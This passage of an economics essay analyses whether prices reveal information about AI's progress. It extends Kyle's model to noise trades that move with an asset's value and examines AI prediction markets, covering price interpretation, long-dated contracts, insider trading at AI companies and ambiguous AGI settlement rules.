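Most of the obvious explanations for the gap don't help. If market makers keep some of the noise traders' losses, informed traders earn even less than 0.04%. Information is more than three times as valuable on days when companies report their earnings, but those days make up only about 1% of the sample. Informed traders might earn most in crises, when money is worth most to them, but Kadan and Manela calculate that this would raise the figure to at most 0.08%. Dow and Gorton's fund managers, who trade in order to look informed, might explain part of the gap, since their clients would be paying for research that never happened.

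A small profit doesn't show on its own that little is left to find, though Kadan and Manela suggest the market may be that efficient. In Kyle's model, the informed trader's profit is proportional to the amount of noise, but the informativeness of the price doesn't depend on noise. The same low profit could therefore come from a price that reveals nearly everything or very little. Their estimate also covers only information about the next day's closing price, so it doesn't show what a good forecast of AI's effects in twenty years would be worth to a trader. It doesn't cover government bonds either.

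Some investors may also lose more than the method can detect. In 1971, Jack Treynor described people who trade on news that the price already reflects, such as someone who buys a chipmaker's shares after reading about its new product in the newspaper. If such people also tend to pick the wrong shares, they lose money even when their orders don't move the price. In Taiwan between 1995 and 1999, individual investors' poor choices of shares cost them about 0.6% of the stock market's value each year, according to a study that Kadan and Manela cite. A similar loss in the United States would close the gap, but nobody has made a comparable estimate there. Systematically wrong orders also violate Kyle's assumption that noise is unrelated to value. *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments* (Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov, 2014) drops that assumption from his one-round model.

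## When noise trades move with the asset's true value

Kyle's model assumes that noise orders are unrelated to the asset's true value. That assumption may be wrong for AI shares. Suppose people try a new chatbot and buy shares in its developer because the chatbot amazed them, knowing nothing about the company's costs, contracts or rivals. Better chatbots amaze more people and probably also earn more for their developers, so these purchases tend to be largest when the shares are worth most. Such trades are *value-correlated noise*. The correlation is negative if people buy most eagerly when the asset is worth least.

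Noise trades that move with the asset's value are different from noise trades that only move with each other. If a million people make unrelated mistakes, these mostly cancel out, but a shared mood does not. In *Costly Interpretation of Asset Prices* (Mondria, Vives and Yang, 2020), investors misjudge what a price implies, and part of the error is common to all of them. That part moves the price but is unrelated to the asset's value, so the investors' agreement is not evidence that they are right.

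It is also different from buying a share because it has gone up. Past prices contain some information, so trend followers' orders are somewhat correlated with value. But the market maker already knows past prices, so he learns nothing new from these orders. Trend following can also lead rational investors to push prices away from true values, according to a 1990 paper by De Long and others that Arnold and Russ (2024) cite in *Listening to the noise*.

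### Adding the correlation to Kyle's model

Aase, Bjuland and Øksendal (2011), in *Insider trading with partially informed traders*, solved Kyle's one-round model with a correlation ρ between noise orders and value. (In the sections on interest rates, ρ stood for impatience.) The market maker knows ρ. The informed trader knows the value v but not the noise orders, although he can now make a guess about them. On average they will be ρ(σu/σv)(v − p₀), so if he orders x shares he expects a profit of

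(v − p₀ − λx − λρ(σu/σv)(v − p₀)) × x

His best order is x = β(v − p₀), with

β = 1/(2λ) − ρσu/(2σv)

The second term is new. If noise traders tend to buy when he does, they push the price up against him and he orders less. The market maker again sets λ = Cov(v, y)/Var(y), where y is the total of all orders. Both parts of this now include the correlation:

λ = (βσv² + ρσuσv) / (β²σv² + σu² + 2βρσuσv)

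Solving the two equations together gives

λ = σv / (σu√(4 − 3ρ²)) and β = (σu/2σv)(√(4 − 3ρ²) − ρ)

The share of the variance in v that the price removes is the squared correlation between v and y. Aase and colleagues give a longer expression for it, which simplifies to

informativeness = ½(1 + ρ/√(4 − 3ρ²))

When ρ = 0, these are Kyle's results. The table uses the share from the previous section, which is worth $100 on average with a standard deviation of $10. Noise orders have a standard deviation of 10,000 shares. The middle columns show the results when the share turns out to be worth $112.

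| ρ | Price impact of 1,000 shares | Informed order | Average noise order | Average price | Informed profit, averaged over all values | Variance removed by the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | $0.55 | 13,817 | −6,000 | $104.34 | $73,500 | 36% |
| 0 | $0.50 | 12,000 | 0 | $106.00 | $50,000 | 50% |
| 0.5 | $0.55 | 7,817 | 6,000 | $107.66 | $23,500 | 64% |
| 0.9 | $0.80 | 2,118 | 10,800 | $110.31 | $2,500 | 86% |

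When ρ is 0.5, noise trades tend to push the price toward the asset's true value, and the informed trader makes less than half as much money as when ρ is 0. When ρ is −0.5, noise traders tend to sell when a share is worth more than people think. The informed trader buys more and earns more, but his extra buying doesn't fully offset their selling. As in Kyle's model, the amount of noise doesn't affect how informative the price is.

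The price reveals everything if ρ = 1 and nothing if ρ = −1. Lambert and colleagues give an example of the second case, in which noise traders always order exactly the opposite of what the asset's value would justify. The informed trader's order cancels theirs, so total orders are always zero and the price never moves. Lambert and colleagues also calculate that noise traders can lose up to σvσu on average if their orders may depend on value, compared with ½σvσu if they may not. The loss also reaches σvσu in Aase and colleagues' model as ρ approaches −1.

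Aase and colleagues call noise traders with a positive ρ "partially informed" and suggest that someone has manipulated those with a negative ρ. The formulas don't depend on either interpretation. If their orders have the same correlation with value, traders who have studied the company badly affect the price in the same way as traders who are merely excited.

### What happens with many informed traders

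Lambert and colleagues allow almost any pattern of correlations between value, noise orders and different traders' signals, as long as everything is normally distributed. They then let the number of informed traders grow. If noise orders are positively correlated or uncorrelated with value, given what the other participants know, the price comes to reflect all the information in the market, including any that only the noise orders contain. A crowd's excitement could therefore add information to the price that no expert has. If the correlation is negative, the price reflects everything except the information in the noise orders.

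The difference arises because buying always raises the price in this model. If noise purchases are good news about the asset's value, the market can weight them correctly. The price should fall when they are bad news, but that can't happen in equilibrium. Instead, informed traders' orders grow so large that the noise has almost no effect.

Negative correlation therefore does little harm if very many people have good information. But their profits shrink towards zero as their number grows, so people who had to pay for the information wouldn't stay in the market.

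### When helpful noise drives out research

Suppose traders can pay to learn the share's exact value, and everyone knows how many have paid. More traders pay as long as the next one would at least break even. The table extends Aase and colleagues' model to several informed traders, which they did not do.

| ρ | Traders who pay $30,000 | Variance removed | Traders who pay $20,000 | Variance removed |
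|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | 57% | 2 | 57% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 25% | 1 | 64% |

If the information costs $30,000, helpful noise makes the price half as informative as unrelated noise does. With helpful noise, a lone informed trader would earn only $23,500, so nobody does the research. The price still removes 25% of the variance (ρ², when all orders are noise), because the market maker knows that the crowd is right more often than not. Harmful noise makes the price most informative, because the profits from trading against it pay for two researchers. At $20,000, unrelated noise makes the price most informative. So knowing that a crowd's enthusiasm follows real progress isn't enough to conclude that the crowd makes prices more informative.

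Wang (2023), in *Correlation Neglect and Financial Markets*, finds a milder version of this effect in a market with many small traders. Some of them are naive and treat repeated news as independent reports. If n reports each have a precision of 1 (one divided by the variance of the error) and their errors have a correlation of c, their combined precision is n/(1 + (n − 1)c). With ten reports and a correlation of 0.5, the combined precision is 1.8, but naive traders believe it is 10.

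Naive traders who buy the reports therefore trade too aggressively. Since the reports contain some real information, this trading moves more of that information into the price, and rational traders respond by buying fewer reports. As long as some rational traders still buy them, the two effects cancel and the price is exactly as informative as before. But fewer traders in total are informed, the market becomes less liquid, and the risk of mispricing rises. Traders seem likely to make this mistake with AI news, because hundreds of articles may repeat one company's announcement.

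### When nobody knows the correlation

The market maker's rule in these models is right only if he knows ρ. Suppose he and the informed trader both believe ρ is 0.5, perhaps because earlier enthusiasts were often right, but newer enthusiasts are buying for other reasons. The next table shows what share of the variance in value disappears for someone who uses the price as their estimate of value. The last column shows the same share if both had believed that noise was unrelated to value.

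| Actual ρ | Variance removed if both believe ρ = 0.5 | Variance removed if both believe ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 75% |
| 0 | 28% | 50% |
| −0.5 | −7% | 25% |

The negative figure means people who trust the price make larger errors than people who ignore it. The market maker raises the price when the crowd buys, but here the crowd tends to buy when the share is worth less. Even an observer who knew the true correlation could remove only 3% of the variance by looking at the price.

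Believing that noise is unrelated to value is safer. The market maker's price impact is then right whatever the true correlation is, and only the price's informativeness changes. When the crowd does help, the price removes 75% of the variance instead of 64%, because an informed trader who doesn't expect that help trades more aggressively.

A market maker could estimate ρ by comparing past orders with what assets later turned out to be worth. That is feasible for quarterly earnings but not for the arrival of transformative AI. The size of price impact doesn't reveal the sign of ρ either, because the formula for λ gives the same value for ρ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5.

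Banerjee and Green (2015), in *Signal or noise?*, studied a related problem, in which rational investors don't know whether the people they trade with are informed. The other traders either have a real signal about next period's dividend or have a worthless one that they believe in. The rational investors can work out from prices and quantities what the signal is, but not whether it is real. Let π be the chance that it is real, S the signal (measured from its average), and k the share of its variance that reflects the dividend if it is real. After seeing S, the rational investors' uncertainty about the dividend is

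variance = σ²(1 − πk) + π(1 − π)(kS)²

The last term grows with the size of the signal. The more excited the other traders are, the more it matters whether they know something, so risk-averse investors demand a larger discount as compensation for not knowing. This discount adds to the fall in the price after bad news and offsets part of the rise after good news.

For example, suppose an asset has an expected payoff of $100 and a standard deviation of $10, and π and k are both one half. Suppose also that investors are risk-averse enough that it sells for $94 when the signal is neutral. A signal $20 above average raises the price by $7.67, while one $20 below average lowers it by $9. Banerjee and Green show that better news can even lower the price if investors are risk-averse enough. They say their results remain qualitatively the same if the noise traders' signal is partly informative but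 those traders overrate it, which is a form of value-correlated noise.

Banerjee and Green point out that the signal could also be public news of uncertain quality. An impressive AI demonstration is one example. If a developer's shares rise only slightly after it, investors may think the product is mediocre, or they may think it could be extraordinary but not know whether to believe the demonstration. The asymmetry is not strong evidence for the theory, because other models predict it too. Banerjee and Green mention that regime-switching models produce it when investors are unsure what state the economy is in.

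### Learning about the noise

Traders can also research the noise itself, for example by using software to analyze small investors' posts on message boards. If a fund learns that a surge of buying comes from people with no information, it can sell to them and keep the price closer to the asset's value.

In models with a single round of trading, prices become more informative when investors learn about noise. In Marmora and Rytchkov's *Learning about noise* (2018), investors divide a limited capacity for research between the asset and the noise. The paper finds this effect, and also that the price can be most informative when most investors study noise. *Listening to the Noise in Financial Markets* (2023), an earlier version of Arnold and Russ's paper, also finds that learning about noise makes the price more informative, even though it can crowd out research on the asset.

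An example by Lambert and colleagues shows why traders may not want to learn about other traders' errors. One trader knows an asset's value and another has a noisy estimate of it. If the first trader also learns the second one's error, he trades against half of it. By the formula for informativeness, the share of the variance that the price removes rises from 57% to 58%. But the first trader's profit falls by about 4%, because his rival now trades more boldly and the market maker reacts more strongly to orders. So he wouldn't pay to learn the error, at least if the others would know.

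Arnold and Russ reach a less favourable conclusion when there are two rounds of trading, because learning about future noise can make today's price less informative. If funds expect small investors to buy next week, they buy this week to sell to them at a higher price, which raises today's price for a reason unrelated to value. In the version of the model where traders have no information about current noise, today's price is most informative when the signal about future noise is useless. As the signal improves, the price becomes less informative at first and then recovers. It recovers because traders who know next week's noise very precisely will cancel most of it when it arrives, which leaves little to gain by buying early.

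The size of the effect depends on how volatile future noise is. If every variance in the model and the traders' risk tolerance equal 1, Arnold and Russ's formulas imply that a signal about future noise lowers today's informativeness from 50% to 49.6% at worst. If next week's noise instead has ten times the standard deviation of this week's, informativeness can fall from 50% to 17%. Early trading on sentiment therefore lowers informativeness most before a craze like the one of January 2021, when buyers who had coordinated on message boards drove GameStop's shares from $20 to $480.

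The two results are compatible because the first is about current noise and the second is about future noise. Message boards probably contain information about both. Arnold and Russ note that, by one measure, US share prices became much less informative in the 2010s, as trading on social media sentiment was growing. They consider this consistent with their model, but many other things about the stock market changed in that decade.

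### Evidence from small investors

Economists often treat small investors as noise traders, but whether these investors' purchases predict returns is weaker evidence about ρ than it seems. In Aase and colleagues' model, noise traders lose money on average whenever ρ is below 1, because their own orders push up the price they pay. In the share example, noise traders who buy 10,000 shares overpay by an average of $7.35 per share when ρ is −0.5, $5.00 when it is 0, and still $2.35 when it is 0.5.

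Heavy losses, such as those of individual investors in Taiwan in the late 1990s, therefore don't prove that a crowd buys at the wrong times. To estimate ρ, an economist would need to compare the losses with the price impact of the orders.

Arnold and Russ list studies in which public mood predicted share prices or returns. The studies measured mood using Yahoo message boards, Facebook's Gross National Happiness Index, internet searches and Twitter posts. Arnold and Russ interpret the results as a sign that mood predicts future noise trading. If excited people buy over several days, Monday's excitement predicts Tuesday's purchases and so Tuesday's price. Mood can therefore predict returns without having any connection to value.

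The price should stay up after the buying stops if the crowd's excitement follows real value, and fall back if the excitement only predicts more buying. A study that Wang cites, by Jiao, Veiga and Walther (2020), points towards the second explanation. They found that heavy social media coverage of a share led to volatile returns and heavy trading, and that some traders mistake repeated stories for new information. The studies of mood that Arnold and Russ list date from 1998 to 2020, before the boom in AI shares. A crowd that was wrong about other shares could be right about AI, or the reverse.

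### Enthusiasts, frightened workers and savers

The sign of ρ probably differs between groups of traders and between assets:

| Who trades | What moves them | Likely sign of ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts who buy AI shares | Impressive products | Positive while excitement follows progress that will earn profits |
| Workers who buy AI shares as insurance | Fear that AI will replace them | Positive if listed companies gain from replacing them |
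| Savers who buy government bonds | Fear of losing their income | Negative if AI raises interest rates, positive if it lowers them |

Enthusiasts are the least predictable group. People who use a product can notice that it has improved, but using it doesn't tell them that a rival is about to offer the same thing for free. If competition passes the benefits of AI to customers, excitement could peak just as developers' profits start to fall, which would make ρ negative. Market makers who had learned to trust the enthusiasts would then be like those in the earlier table who wrongly believed that ρ was 0.5.

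In Chen's model of AI shares, the hedgers are workers. Their fear may inflate the price, but changes in the price can still be informative. If real progress frightens more workers into buying, their orders push the price up when AI dividends are about to rise. But if workers are reacting to a private company pulling ahead, they may buy shares in the listed companies that are about to lose to it.

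For savers, the sign of ρ depends on how AI affects interest rates. Suppose Chow and colleagues are right that nearer transformative AI makes long-term bonds worth less. If alarming progress also makes workers save more, and they put the money into these bonds, they buy more as the bonds' true value falls, so ρ is negative. With ρ at −0.5, the price would remove only 36% of the uncertainty in the one-round model. An informed trader would also earn the most by selling at such times, if he could bear the risks of a short sale.

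If AI instead lowers interest rates, as in some of the models described earlier, the same savers buy when bonds are worth most, so their purchases make the price more informative. When bond prices rise after a startling AI release, an observer who doesn't know which way AI moves interest rates therefore can't tell whether the savers' purchases are obscuring AI's effect or revealing it.

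## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms on AI

Unlike with a bond, it is clear which way AI should move the price of a prediction market contract. If a contract pays a dollar when OpenAI announces artificial general intelligence (AGI), its price should rise as the announcement becomes more likely. But it is hard to infer a probability from the price, and to infer what people want to know about AI from an announcement.

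People trade such contracts for real money on Polymarket and Kalshi, the two major sites. Manifold runs similar markets with play money. On Metaculus, volunteers submit probabilities, or distributions over dates, instead of trading. The site combines these into a community forecast and later scores each forecaster.

### AI contracts in 2026

Traders can bet on which company has the best model, when a company will release its next one, and whether OpenAI will say it has built AGI. By 28 October, Polymarket users had traded $6 million of contracts on the timing of Anthropic's planned stock market listing and about $3 million on the company's closing value, according to The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026).

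The table gives prices from several dates in 2026. Those for October's best model come from 吳 (2026), in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, and the year-end price from Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*. ClearMarket (2026) and Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* give the AGI prices, and the last row comes from Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*

| Contract | Price of YES | Volume | Deadline |
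|---|---|---|---|
| Google has the best model in October (Polymarket) | 70¢, 13 October | | 31 October 2026 |
| Anthropic has the best model in October (Polymarket) | 23¢, 13 October | | 31 October 2026 |
| OpenAI has the best model in October (Polymarket) | under 1¢, 13 October | | 31 October 2026 |
| Google has the best model at year-end (Polymarket) | 12¢, late July | $1,400 | 31 December 2026 |
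| OpenAI announces AGI (Polymarket) | 12¢, 3 June | $78,000 | 31 December 2026 |
| OpenAI announces AGI (Kalshi) | 15¢, April | | 31 December 2026 |
| OpenAI announces AGI (Kalshi) | 26¢, April | | 31 December 2027 |
| OpenAI announces AGI (Kalshi) | 44¢, April | | 31 December 2029 |
| Anthropic lists at $1.50–1.75 trillion (Polymarket) | 65.5¢, 4 November | $68,000 | 31 December 2027 |

If Kalshi's prices were probabilities, an announcement would have about a 13% chance in each year from 2027 to 2029, given none in earlier years. Traders seem to have had no particular year in mind.

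Some of these markets are tiny. In late July, nobody had yet traded the year-end contract on DeepSeek. Orrery also listed contracts on unnamed companies, such as "Company B", at 50 cents each with no trades. That price is presumably a default setting, not anyone's forecast.

Contracts with nearer deadlines attract more money. According to Polymarket Explorer, traders had exchanged $1.82 million on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June. But they had also traded $634,000 of the equivalent contract on Alibaba, even though its price implied practically no chance of winning. High volume therefore doesn't show that many people disagree about a question or have studied it.

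The amount of money bet on model release dates varies widely. In June, 202 traders had bet a total of $10,000 on whether OpenAI would release GPT-6 by 30 September, according to Polymarket Explorer. According to Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?*, the ten contracts on GPT-6's release date together traded about $16,300 a day in August, the month before the launch. But bets on one OpenAI model came to nearly $10 million, Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI*.

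Even the price can be ambiguous. On 4 November, Polymarket gave three different chances that Anthropic would list at $1.50–1.75 trillion: 62.8%, 65.5% and 68%. A YES contract cost 68.3 cents and a NO contract 37.3 cents. Buying NO is equivalent to selling YES for 62.7 cents, and 65.5 cents is halfway between the two YES prices. Buying YES on all eight possible outcomes would have cost $1.14 for a guaranteed payout of $1. Polymarket tells users that a price of 68 cents implies a 68% chance, but the gap between its two YES prices left the probability uncertain by more than five percentage points.

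### When a price equals the average belief

The economist Charles Manski objected in a 2006 paper that the price of a contract need not equal the average belief of the people trading it. He assumed that traders care only about their expected winnings and that each has a fixed budget. Anyone who thinks the chance is above the price then spends the whole budget on YES, and everyone else spends theirs on NO. At a price of 12 cents, $12 buys 100 YES contracts and $88 buys 100 NO contracts, so the two sides match only if optimists have 12% of the money. In general,

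price = share of the money held by people who think the chance is above the price

The price doesn't show how far a trader's belief is above it. At a price of p, the average belief (weighted by money) could be anywhere from p² to 2p − p². For Polymarket's 12-cent AGI contract, the range is 1.4% to 22.6%.

Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied the same year that people rarely bet everything they have. Suppose traders instead value an extra dollar in inverse proportion to their wealth. Someone with wealth W who thinks the chance is q then buys

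W × (q − p) / (p(1 − p))

contracts, where a negative number means selling. Traders who disagree strongly with the price now bet more than those who disagree slightly. Purchases and sales balance when p equals the average of q, weighted by wealth. If wealth is unrelated to belief, the price is exactly the average belief.

Suppose optimists have 12% of the money and everyone else thinks the chance is 5%:

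| What the optimists believe | Average belief | Price in Manski's model | Price in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15.2% | 12¢ | 15.2¢ |
| 20% | 6.8% | 12¢ | 6.8¢ |

Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the price usually stays close to the average belief under other reasonable attitudes to risk, though less so when the price is near zero or one. Their assumptions are more realistic than Manski's, but AI is a difficult case because beliefs about AGI vary widely, and people who think it is near may have got rich from AI shares, which would give their views more weight in the price. They would also be richer if AGI arrived, which pushes the price down, as it did for the boom contract in the first section. Even when the price matches the average belief, its accuracy depends on how well informed the traders are.

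### Contracts that take years to pay

Long delays are a more serious problem than Manski's. Suppose a contract pays $1 in nine years if some AI event has happened by then, and informed traders know the event has a 5% chance. They can earn 5% a year elsewhere, but the site pays no interest on their money.

At a 5% annual discount rate, a certain dollar in nine years is worth 1/1.05⁹, or 64.5 cents, today. For a trader who thinks the event has a 5% chance of happening, YES is therefore worth 0.05 × 64.5 = 3.2 cents, and NO is worth 0.95 × 64.5 = 61.2 cents. They buy YES only below 3.2 cents. NO costs a dollar minus the price of YES, so they bet against the event only if YES costs more than 38.8 cents.

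Noise trades can leave the price anywhere between 3.2 and 38.8 cents without giving informed traders a reason to correct it, unless they expect to resell soon at a better price. If enthusiasts push YES up to 30 cents, a trader who bets against them pays 70 cents for an expected 95 cents nine years later. That return of about 3.5% a year is less than the trader could earn elsewhere. For an unlikely event, most of the range lies above the true probability, so a long-dated contract can easily make the event look much too likely.

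Paying interest solves much of this problem. Kalshi began paying interest on cash and open positions in 2024, at first about 4% a year. In 2025 Polymarket introduced a 4% yearly reward for holding positions in selected long-running markets. Both sites can change their rates. The table is based on a site that pays interest once a year on the amount staked, and on traders who then invest the interest at 5%.

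| Interest the site pays | Informed traders buy YES below | Informed traders sell YES above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2¢ | 38.8¢ |
| 3% | 4.1¢ | 22.2¢ |
| 4% | 4.5¢ | 14.4¢ |
| 5% | 5.0¢ | 5.0¢ |

At 4%, the range shrinks from 36 cents to 10 cents, but the price can still be almost three times the true probability. The problem disappears only if the site pays traders as much as they could earn elsewhere.

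The delay matters less for contracts that end soon. With six months left and no interest, the range is 4.9 to 7.3 cents. Kalshi's contract on an AGI announcement by the end of 2029 had almost four years left in April 2026, when it was priced at 44 cents. Without interest, informed traders would have no reason to trade at that price if they put the chance anywhere between 33% and 53%. With 4% interest, that range narrows to roughly 42–46%.

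Traders using play money don't face this cost because they can't invest it in bonds. But a Manifold user who leaves play money in a nine-year market gives up the chance to win more in other markets. Forecasters on Metaculus stake nothing, so the only drawback of a distant date is the long wait for their score.

### Whether noise and manipulation harm accuracy

Someone might try to move a price, for example to make a company's new model look imminent. In 2009, Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea added such a manipulator to a version of Kyle's model and argued that he can make the price more accurate. If other traders don't know what price he wants, his orders are like extra noise, and his losses attract more informed traders. Traders who know which way he pushes on average allow for it.

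The argument depends on how much money informed traders can win. Under Kyle's formula, an informed trader earns about $1,000 on average if a contract has a 50% chance of paying a dollar and noise orders have a standard deviation of 4,000 contracts. This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes normally distributed values. A manipulator whose own orders have a standard deviation of 40,000 contracts would raise the informed trader's average profit to about $10,000, which could pay for much more research.

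Laboratory experiments support part of this. Hanson, Oprea and David Porter gave some participants a bonus for pushing the price up. Those participants bid more, but the others changed the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the market price was no less accurate. In a later experiment by Oprea and colleagues, manipulators tried to mislead observers who had to forecast an asset's value from its price. The experiment found no evidence that the observers' forecasts got worse. Both experiments were short and had informed participants already present, so neither shows that anyone would join a small market to correct its price on a question that takes years to settle.

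In a 2025 field experiment, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi made random trades in 817 Manifold markets and found that the effects on prices faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Prices were harder to move in markets with more traders, more trading volume, or probability estimates available elsewhere. Manifold uses play money, so its users have less reason to correct errors, but some real-money AI contracts have fewer active traders than a popular Manifold question.

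Trading volume on Kalshi and Polymarket can also be misleading because of *wash trading*, in which someone trades with himself to make a market look busy. A team at Columbia University estimated in 2025 that wash trades probably made up about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over three years, peaking at almost 60% in December 2024. Wash trades don't necessarily distort the price, but they make volume a poor measure of how much thought has gone into the price.

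Studies of *calibration* compare prices with how often the events happen. In 2025, Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan examined more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts. Prices were informative and became more accurate as the deadline approached, but cheap contracts paid off less often than their prices implied. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average.

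The Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, found the opposite bias when it compared the results of 645 contests in the 2026 primary elections with Kalshi's odds from the day before. *Betting on the Ballot* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that underdogs in competitive races won about 30% more often than their prices implied. At that rate, a candidate priced at 20 cents would win 26% of the time. The group campaigns on public issues, and the result depends on which races it counted as competitive.

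Neither study is a good guide to AI contracts. Sports make up more than 85% of trading on Kalshi, according to a congressional analysis cited by HR NEWS, and sports bettors soon find out whether they were right. The bias that Bürgi and colleagues found would make a 12-cent AGI contract overpriced, while the bias in the primaries would make it underpriced, so nobody can correct the price without knowing the direction of the bias.

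### Insiders at AI companies

OpenAI's staff can know a model's release date long before the public does. News emerged in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets. The company has not named the employee or described the trades, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED.

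Unusual Whales, a financial analytics firm, searched for suspicious trades around events at OpenAI and found 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts. Thirteen new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser. After the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, another new account bet on his return, made more than $16,000 and stopped trading. Thirteen new accounts betting on the same event within hours are hard to explain by luck, but these patterns don't prove that insiders placed the bets, since a search for well-timed trades will also find lucky ones.

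Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can see an account's trades, but not who owns it. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). He has an obvious interest in saying so, and a visible trade is useful evidence only if investigators can connect it to a person.

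OpenAI forbids staff to use confidential information in outside markets, and Drew describes other companies rushing to stop their employees from doing so. The exchange Kalshi also reported suspicious trading to its US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and tightened its compliance procedures. In a case outside AI, an employee of the YouTuber MrBeast was suspended and fined more than $20,000, according to Tech Times. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reported that by June the exchanges were trying to curb insider trading under pressure from Congress. In September, a KPMG employee reportedly faced charges over Polymarket bets on companies that the firm audits (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*).

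Insider trading can make prices more accurate, because it moves them towards what insiders know, but it also makes trading more expensive for everyone else. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a model is released has a 50% chance of paying. Insiders who know the answer place one order in ten, and other people are equally likely to buy or sell. A market maker who sees someone buy YES should then raise his estimate of the chance of release to 55%, and one who sees someone sell should lower it to 45%. To break even, he therefore sells YES at 55 cents and buys it at 45.

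| Orders that come from insiders | Price to buy YES | Price to sell YES | Gain for an outsider who correctly puts the chance at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50¢ | 50¢ | 10¢ |
| 10% | 55¢ | 45¢ | 5¢ |
| 40% | 70¢ | 30¢ | none |

With more insiders, each order moves the price further towards the truth, but the outsider's research becomes worthless. Noise traders also lose more, and if they leave, the insiders have nobody to profit from.

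The loss of outside forecasters matters most before anyone inside the company knows the answer. Six months before a release, OpenAI may not have decided on a date, and the best available forecast may come from an outsider who studies its past releases and data centres. If insiders have driven that person out of the market, the price could be poor until the last week before the release, even if it is very good after that.

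Employees may also know how well an unreleased model works, which has some bearing on longer-term progress. But nobody at OpenAI knows when transformative AI will arrive. Insider trading can therefore make release-date contracts very accurate without revealing much more about AI timelines.

### What the rules reward

Even a perfect forecast of whether a contract will pay may not answer the question that interests people. On 13 October, the Polymarket price implied a less than 1% chance that OpenAI would have the best model that month. Yet OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and by OpenAI's own figures it scored 98% on a very difficult mathematics test and 99.9% on a set of puzzles, as Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes.

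The likely explanation is the rule. Polymarket's year-end version of the contract pays out on the company whose model ranks first on the Arena leaderboard. A model can be excellent at mathematics and still come second on a test of which answers people like. If two companies tie even after other tiebreakers, the one that comes first in the alphabet wins, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*

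Other sites settle the same question differently. Under Kalshi's rules for the end of 2024, the contract did not pay if there was a tie. *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?*, a Manifold market that otherwise copied Kalshi's result, split the payout equally in a tie. Under one set of Kalshi terms, a contract pays if a company's model ranks first on *any* day before the deadline. Several companies can meet that condition, so their contract prices can correctly add up to more than a dollar.

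The outcome of a contract on an AI model release can depend as much on the model's name as on its capabilities, so the contract's price is partly a forecast of how the company will market its product. Polymarket's contract on GPT-6 required a model with that name or a recognised successor to GPT-5, and a model labelled GPT-5.5 would not count. It also excluded private access and closed trials, according to Polymarket Explorer. Under Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* terms, the company that makes the model is the official source for whether the model has been released.

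The problem is worst for AGI. Kalshi's contract pays if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI. Polymarket's relies mainly on OpenAI or its representatives but also allows for "a consensus of credible reporting", according to Polymarket Explorer. At the Astra launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" and "For me personally, I do think we're there." A YES holder could call that an announcement by an official representative, while a NO holder could call it a personal opinion. Neither remark shows that Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

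OpenAI's incentives also affect the odds that it will announce AGI. Until April 2026, its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would have ended once it was judged to have reached AGI. On 27 April the two companies agreed that the payments would run through 2030 regardless of technical progress, Tech Trenches reports. This removed a financial reason for OpenAI to claim AGI, so a trader could reasonably have paid less for a contract on an announcement without changing any view about the technology.

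When a rule is unclear, Polymarket and Kalshi can reach different decisions about the same event. After the rapper Cardi B danced on stage during the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, Polymarket decided that she had performed, while Kalshi in effect gave refunds, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026). At least one Kalshi trader complained to the CFTC, as Cohen (2026) reported. Deciding whether a company has built AGI is much harder than deciding whether someone performed at a concert. A contract on serious AI accidents would raise similar arguments, for instance over whether to count an accident in which a person also made a mistake.

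Polymarket settles many disputes through UMA, where holders of a digital token vote on the outcome, so someone with enough tokens can manipulate the vote itself. In March 2025, a contract worth about $7 million paid out as though Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries had not signed one. Traders accused a large token holder of swinging the vote, and Polymarket refused refunds. Hanson and Oprea's argument doesn't apply here, because informed traders can correct a wrong price but can't outvote someone who owns more tokens. This risk also affects prices before the vote, since traders who fear a wrong decision will pay less for a contract that should win.

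### The AGI questions on Metaculus

Metaculus has tried to avoid depending on a company's announcement by writing detailed tests. Its main question, which Andrews and Farboodi used to sort model releases, asks when someone will build, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. A single system has to do four things:

- pass a two-hour conversation test in which expert judges try to tell it from a human, using text, images and sound
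- assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, using robotic hands or the equivalent
- score at least 75% in every subject of a broad knowledge exam, and 90% on average
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

A separate question on "weakly general" AI does not require a robot. To qualify, a system has to pass a conversation test, resolve ambiguous pronouns in difficult sentences, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college entrance exam), and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

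These criteria are much clearer than "AGI", but they can still fail to track AI's economic effects. An AI that automated most office work but couldn't build a model car would transform the economy without resolving the main question, which could stay open for years until robots met the last requirement. A system could also pass all four tests but be too expensive to use.

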